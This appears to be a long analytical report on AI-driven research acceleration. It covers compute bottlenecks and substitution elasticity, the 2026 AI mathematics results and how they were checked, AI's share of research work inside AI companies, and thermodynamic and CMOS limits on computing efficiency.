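The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with plenty of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one sets a ceiling on output. When σ is zero, more of one input adds nothing without more of the other, just as a second driver is no use without a second bus.

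The standard formula for research effort, with K for experimental compute and L for thinking, is

effort = (αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The weight α (alpha) reflects how important computing is at the start. If K stays fixed and σ is below 1, the thinking term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and effort can never rise by more than a factor of α<sup>1/ρ</sup>. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out these ceilings with α at one half. The same formula gives the effect of having 500 times as much thinking, before any parallelisation penalty:

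| σ | Effort with 500 times the thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.6 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 9 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 14 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 22 times | none |

The ceilings are also very sensitive to α, the weight of computing, which Forethought treats as less important. With σ at 0.83, raising α from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8, while cutting it to one third raises the ceiling to 243. If companies spend their budgets well, α should roughly match the share they spend on computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training a leading model went on researchers' salaries, which points towards the lower ceiling of about 8.

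*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 1 for research as a whole, with a weight of 70% for thinking and 30% for physical labour and equipment. Under that assumption, 500 times as much thinking in the same laboratories multiplies research effort by about 77. But a million times as much would multiply it by 16,000 with no extra equipment, which is hard to believe for biology.

Nobody knows σ for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate it, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking and computing good substitutes.

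Their second model counts experiments near the size of the largest training run instead of raw computing power. The largest runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would achieve nothing extra without more large experiments.

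Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch estimated that research computing that year was nine times as large as final training computing, though the two figures may separate research from training differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one near zero. The higher estimate also fell to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way.

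The answer matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, this can happen only if φ is above 1. That would mean past discoveries make new ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experimental compute out of its model, so an AI company could meet that paper's condition for acceleration and still run out of chips for experiments.

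### Why the bottleneck may be weaker than it looks

Epoch AI has argued that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing and that a similar value would soon stop a software explosion. In the table, a value of 0.71 gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies by about a factor of two. Forethought calls it a "truly heroic" extrapolation to apply the result to a thousandfold or millionfold increase in thinking. Companies may also need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of workers and equipment, which would explain why long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher. Fast AI workers might reorganise their own research in weeks.

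Another reason is that the workers could become more capable as well as more numerous. Forethought mentions a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Manufacturing data provide little evidence about the effect of better researchers.

More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If the computation needed to train a given model halves, the company can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality. This doesn't help if only near-frontier experiments count, because the frontier moves up too. But Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's AI chips could support has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, and algorithms kept improving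 anyway. This is a strong objection to a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers was also rising and might have offset the bottleneck's effect.

Forethought guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, which would mean the bottleneck has little effect at first but a large one after several orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI research, once automated, raises effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gain from better software) by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more chips. At recent rates, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, that much progress takes between four and five years. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60% chance of more than three years'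 progress in under a year, and about 20% for more than ten. The two forecasts are roughly consistent, but they aren't independent, because Davidson also wrote the Forethought note.

### How close AI research is to feeding itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the argument about σ by asking how each improvement in models affects research. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their rough calibration, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. Doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency again. So progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

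The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using the company's models, or about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

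The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper, and it covers only the work of engineers, not all research. But an average over the whole period hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising. The calculation also holds computing power constant, while AI companies keep buying chips. AI progress could therefore speed up well before the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

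They also warn that growth may come in spurts. If training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can't fall below the cost of the other. Some processes have little room to improve. A program that already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency can at most double its speed. AI may get very good at this kind of tuning, where a computer can score every attempt, without getting better at finding new designs or at work outside AI.

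### Chollet's argument and two replies

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, took the idea of a bottleneck much further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes it at length. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.)

Chollet argued that civilisation as a whole, with its books, instruments and people, solves problems, and that a single brain is only a small part of this. He thought a clever child who grew up alone in a jungle would invent almost nothing. Because people with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional power over the world, he concluded that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do. He also argued that if one part of the system starts improving itself, other parts "will inevitably start acting as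 bottlenecks". His example was science, which keeps improving its own tools but, by his account, advances at a steady pace. This argument is about a mind's surroundings, whereas he later claimed that intelligence itself has an upper bound.

MIRI replies that the same reasoning, applied to chimpanzees, would wrongly predict that humans couldn't reach the Moon. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest never built a rocket. Groups of people may be a poor guide to what one larger mind could do. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online, perhaps because speech is a slow way to connect brains. People often find ways around bottlenecks, which is how the world economy has kept growing.

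MIRI's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that passed the best human Go players in three days by playing against itself. The rules of Go fit into a short program, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games and learn from each one without waiting for results from the outside world. Biologists have no such program for the human body, so the example supports the case for mathematics and software better than the case for biology.

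Chollet also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. That is hard to reconcile with the high salaries AI companies pay researchers. MIRI guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had only today's computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. By the fixed-step formula, this implies that only about 2% of the work can't be sped up, which looks too low for a field that spends most of its computing power on experiments. But MIRI's guess allows for researchers choosing smaller experiments, and even a speedup far below 50 times could contradict Chollet.

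The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but he did not agree that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks simulating even average people would speed up discovery if there were more of them and they ran faster. He expects progress to keep accelerating, mainly because people use their tools to build better ones.

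American productivity has kept growing, but that growth has taken more and more research effort, which fits part of each view. AI could do more of the thinking in that research without supplying the equipment.

### How hard the most radical technologies are

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that within a year or two a large AI workforce would probably develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology (machines built with control over individual molecules).

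Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that this prediction depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI will become far better than human experts soon after it automates AI research, which Epoch finds quite plausible. The second is that a shortage of expert workers is the main thing that delays these technologies. Epoch says almost nobody has checked the second assumption, because forecasters have spent much more effort on how capable AI will be than on how hard it is to build any particular machine.

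Epoch proposes estimating how long radical technology would take one technology at a time, and doesn't conclude that it would take longer than a few years. A forecaster would first define the technology precisely and state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then work out the steps. Epoch knows of only one public analysis of this kind, by Damon Binder. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

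Similar work without AI has sometimes succeeded. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a liquid-fuel rocket could get to space, 41 years before one reached it. Epoch admits that it chose its examples to make this point, and that a list of failed attempts might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that spaceflight was possible, not when it would happen.

Estimates of what experts as good as today's best could do would still be useful if AI became much smarter than that. If a billion such experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the less capable experts couldn't, the forecaster would at least know which steps had delayed them. For example, a technology that needs ten tests, each lasting a year and designed from the results of the one before, would take ten years with any number of workers, unless they found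 a way to skip some tests.

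## What AI systems have contributed to research so far

If a datacenter can do the research of a large population in any field, it should do so first in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. By late 2026 AI systems were producing mathematics faster than mathematicians could check it. They have produced fewer results in AI research and biology, and most of the figures come from the companies that sell the models.

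### Hundreds of open problems at once

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that the model had only found existing papers he didn't know about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

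The results of 2026 are different in kind from earlier ones. In August OpenAI published ten new results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments and OpenAI's staff with helping to prepare the manuscripts. A solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model.

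In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed OpenAI's AI-written math papers within days of their release. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims full solutions to about 6% of them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model's real success rate could be higher.

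The work took surprisingly little computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between 1 and 20 million tokens. At 20 million tokens each, attempts on all 4,000 problems would take 80 billion tokens. A one-gigawatt site like Abilene could generate that many in about 23 minutes with a model the size of Kimi K2.6 and long contexts, or in about four hours with a model ten times as large. The failed attempts may have used far more tokens than the successful ones, but even a hundred times as many tokens would take the larger model only 16 days.

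The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves the weaker claim that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver that narrows as their imaginary part grows. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed much more than three hours.

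The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. According to GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy*, many of the other papers also combine ideas from distant branches of mathematics and draw on more knowledge than any one person has. Combining existing ideas may be less original than inventing a new theory, but it has solved problems that specialists cared about. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Heriot-Watt University says that probably eight of the ten main problems he had dreamed of seeing solved in his career now have solutions. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, wrote that none of the main open problems he had publicly mentioned was left untouched.

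### What outside checking has found

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI revised 14 of the manuscripts, mostly to repair proofs or correct statements, and withdrew three others within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Errors can spread this way because some of the papers depend on others. For example, the release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

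Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's own count that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author, human or machine, writes out every step of a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before.

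A proof that passes Lean's kernel is almost certainly free of logical mistakes, but the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so one careless declaration can change what a theorem means. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's release in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits that condition. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission.

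The Navier–Stokes proof had a similar problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

Mistakes in formal statements are common even when people are careful. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that mathematicians translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. AI models later audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. Contributors to a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had corrected such mistakes 511 times by 2 October.

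Even so, Lean greatly reduces the amount of checking, because a person has to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. The statement of the zeta result is nine lines long. The main theorem of a project on Brownian motion depends on 227 linked items, and a tool described in *LeanReviewBench* picks out 14 of them for a person to check.

The results without Lean proofs are harder to check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks most of the October papers will turn out to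 be correct or fixable and that some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes a case in which extra reviews by similar models added little. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, OpenAI's coding model Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times without finding a problem. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. One case proves little, but we would expect this result because language models' errors are correlated.

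People have to do the remaining checking, and some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. One expert spending a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need nearly 14 years.

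### Two larger proofs

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, one of them a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in the strict mathematical sense. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving its existence is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. They checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, but they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

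Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes that it matches. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he argues that the model has proved only a weak form of existence, which the official problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. Experts therefore disagree about whether OpenAI has solved the first half of the problem, despite the formal proof and a committee's approval.

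The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone". It builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University began in the 1980s. The programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacle, and Witten believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of skilled labour delayed the proof by some thirty years, and a datacenter could relieve that kind of shortage. He guesses that a solution to the second half of the problem is still far off, because nobody has done comparable groundwork for it.

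On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the full Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof is 17 million lines long. Experts were still assessing it in late November, although some members of the Lean community said they were fully confident, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, considers the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built.

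Knowing that a theorem is true may also be worth less to researchers than understanding why. Dongryul Kim, who works with Caraiani, found in October that an OpenAI proof simplified his research, but he isn't sure anyone understands the proof even now.

### What a fixed budget buys

OpenAI chose which problems to give its model and which results to publish. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which outsiders made both choices in advance. Bloom picked 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026, each hard enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof.

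A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and raised the total to five:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
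| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the original run. Most of the money went on Astra's 172 failed attempts at the other 63 problems. The steep rise in cost fits the pattern from software faults, where some problems are solved almost every time and others hardly ever. Even at $44,000, a result good enough for a leading journal costs less than a year's salary for a junior researcher in the United States.

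Epoch's test may understate what the model can do, because writing the Lean version can be much more work than finding the proof. An earlier OpenAI solution to an Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but its Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems in the set had been solved, with or without AI, by 29 October. That is a quarter of the list in about two months, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. OpenAI may have a better model, a larger budget or a better method than Epoch used, but outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

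### AI research inside the companies

AI companies have published less evidence of what AI has contributed to their own research. Most of what they publish on this is their own measurements of how much of the work their models do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is useful, but the original researchers have already chosen the question and found the answer.

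In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and about 30,000 agents were working at once on one of the company's platforms. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The index measures who does the work and doesn't show how much faster the research goes. It would be just as high if Claude worked at the same pace as the people who did those tasks before.

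Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

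That much help would be a serious obstacle at the scale of Amodei's claim. If a million agents each completed one such task a day, and half of them needed ten minutes of a person's time, the help would take 83,000 hours a day. That is a full day's work for more than 10,000 people, about as many as the frontier AI companies employ. The agents would still do far more than those people could do alone, but a company could not expand from thousands of agents to millions unless each one needed much less help.

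Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few independent tests, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. The agents failed at the part of research that coding tests don't measure. However, two questions are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to satisfy.

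### Who made the discovery

The main claim in biology comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times. Claude may still have contributed something important. But if it started from four years of other people's laboratory work, the discovery doesn't show that a datacenter could have made it alone, and it is weak evidence that AI has removed the need for slow experiments.

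The same question has come up in mathematics. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem. They alleged that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to find the solution. OpenAI denies this.

Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result in the October release cost $100 to $1,000. If the allegation about the $15 million is right, that one solution cost at least 15,000 times as much, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of the hardest problems.

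### More code, few more products

Software gives the clearest evidence of how far activity can rise without a matching rise in finished work, because programmers leave detailed records of both. He et al. (2026) found that developers made 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program). A pull request may fix a serious fault or just tidy up what the AI wrote the day before, so the number can double without users noticing a difference.

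Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but that the number of software releases rose by only 30%. There was no corresponding increase in downloads, which suggests that the extra releases have been of little use to anyone so far.

Amdahl's law roughly explains why. If coding had been about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. The rest of the work would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Anthropic's models write more than 80% of its code, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company that measures its gains by counting tokens, agents or lines of code will therefore overestimate them.

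### What an independent measure would need

An independent measure must use a list of problems that someone other than the developer fixed in advance, and must include every attempt. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell which kinds of problem the model still can't solve, or whether the October results came from the easier problems on the list.

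A test should also fix the budget and the amount of human help. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sets out rules of this kind for a collection of open problems. A model gets four runs at each problem, with up to a million tokens per run, and a solution counts toward the main score only after a mathematician has confirmed it. A million tokens is small by the standards of OpenAI's release, so a fair test of a datacenter would also need much larger budgets.

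No comparable test exists for AI research as a whole. An AI company could run one by giving randomly chosen teams many more agents than the others and counting the improvements that end up in a released model. Outsiders would have to see the records, including those of the teams that found nothing. In biology, a laboratory could seal its unpublished findings before a model starts work and then compare them with what the model proposes. This would have settled most of the argument between Anthropic and the Copenhagen group.

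## How far physics lets computing go

A datacenter with a fixed electricity supply can compute more only if each operation uses less energy. Physics allows that energy to fall by a factor of millions, but current types of chips will probably stop improving long before they reach that limit.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit in a computer is a physical thing with two possible states, such as a wire that is charged or uncharged. To erase it, the computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two different starting states now lead to the same result, but the basic laws of physics never merge two states into one. The lost difference must therefore survive somewhere outside the memory, in the random motion of the surrounding molecules. This doubles the number of arrangements the molecules could be in, which raises their entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup>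 joules per kelvin). Raising entropy by that amount at temperature T takes heat of at least

kT ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this result in 1961. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit. One joule is therefore enough for about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to calculate the maximum number of operations per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. At 10 erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

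This calculation assumes that the computer works at room temperature, erases bits in every operation, and loses no energy in its wires, memory or power supply. It also sets no time limit, because fast erasure uses more energy than the minimum. The count of 10 erasures is rough, but doubling it would only halve the limit.

Cooling the computer doesn't get round the limit. At −269°C, about 4 kelvin, erasing a bit takes some 70 times less energy. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one would use about 70 joules for every joule it removed, which cancels the saving exactly. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at this temperature and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. Its claimed energy advantage over today's chips is a factor of a million, which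 a perfect refrigerator would reduce to about 14,000 and a real one would reduce further. That would still be an enormous gain, but a working processor would require far more than one memory bit.

### The limit of present chip technology

Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, which stores bits as electric charge. When a bit changes, the chip turns nearly all the energy stored in that charge into heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a paper for Epoch AI by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), estimates how much more energy-efficient engineers could make these chips.

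The model adds up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. A 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. Each switch takes 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor with too little energy would flip by accident. The energy lost in a wire rises with its length and with the square of the voltage. Engineers can shorten the wires by shrinking the transistors, but they have hardly reduced the charge that each millimetre of wire holds at a given voltage. They also can't lower the voltage indefinitely. Transistors can in theory work at 0.036 volts, compared with about 0.7 today, but the currents for "on" and "off" would then differ by a factor of only about four. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

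Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers that are four times as long takes about 16 times the energy, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so there is room for roughly a 200-fold improvement. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so 40-fold and 1,000-fold are both quite possible.

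Ho and colleagues cite data showing that the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain over the H100, released in 2022, would take about 21 years, so CMOS would reach its limit in the early 2040s. Smaller transistors alone won't keep up that pace. According to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026), IBM presented a chip technology in June 2026 that is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. At the historical rate, efficiency would have risen 3.6-fold in those five years. Chip designers would have to get the rest from other changes, such as circuits that use shorter numbers or waste fewer transistors.

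The estimate doesn't cover chips that calculate with light or do arithmetic inside their memory. It also excludes a design from MIT and the company Extropic that uses random thermal noise to calculate instead of suppressing it. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports a claimed gain of up to 10,000 times for some AI tasks, but researchers have only simulated the design so far.

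### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

A Toffoli gate avoids this loss by keeping both inputs and flipping a third bit if they are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the inputs. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits, so the gate erases nothing and Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy for it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation with reversible steps like this. To avoid filling its memory with intermediate results, it can copy the answer and then run the computation backwards. This takes about twice as many steps, and the computer still has to use at least Landauer's minimum energy to get rid of errors. But in principle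 it could use far less energy per operation than 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J implies.

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers its charge. An ordinary chip changes its voltages abruptly, which wastes the energy as heat. A reversible chip has to raise and lower its voltages gradually, so that the energy flows back and forth between the logic and the power supply.

The London company Vaire has built a test chip, Ice River, that does both. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Three months earlier, Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's claim that its components could halve the energy needed for many computations. Nobody outside the company had verified that claim. The chip contains only simple circuits such as adders because Vaire put most of its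 effort into the power supply, co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe.

A 30% saving is tiny next to the factor of 3 million between today's chips and Landauer's limit, but it demonstrates a method that could eventually pass that limit. Experts disagree about the prospects of reversible computing. Vaire says it believes all computing will be reversible in 15 years. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* argues that progress beyond the limits of conventional chips will require reversible computing, but Vaire's scientist Michael Frank came from Sandia, so the two views are not fully independent. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records Wolpert as saying that physicists in his field give the idea little attention because they consider it a non-starter. Ice River shows that some saving is possible in a simple circuit,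 but it doesn't show whether a full processor would keep that saving.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle than physics. Earley told FirstPrinciples that a reversible chip run at half speed uses a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of one at full speed for half the power, and a hundredfold saving would take a hundred times as many chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, an operator who bought a second chip to halve the electricity bill would spend $30,000 to save $1,500. Reversible computing will make sense on a large scale only if chips become much cheaper, or if operators can't get more electricity at a reasonable price.

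### Whether the brain is near its limits

If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts, it achieves 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J. That is five times Forethought's figure for today's chips, but Landauer's limit is about 600,000 times higher. Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, so it is uncertain whether the brain is more efficient than today's chips. At the bottom of that range, an H100 is already more efficient than a brain, while at the top, the brain is about as efficient as the best possible CMOS chip.

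The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell argues instead in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit for a computer of its size.

Cannell calculates that a reliable bit needs between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt, roughly 5 to 50 times Landauer's minimum, because a bit with only the minimum energy is wrong about half the time. He then treats every nanometre of wiring as a small device that must use this much energy for each bit it passes along. He gets a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's axons and the dendrites that receive their signals.

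His third step covers the synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. He counts each signal that crosses a synapse as one multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision. Synapses multiply without digital circuits, so they need many charged particles to average out the noise. About 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each use 1.6 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules per multiplication. At 10<sup>14</sup> or more multiplications per second, the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses 10 watts by Cannell's figure, which leaves little room for improvement.

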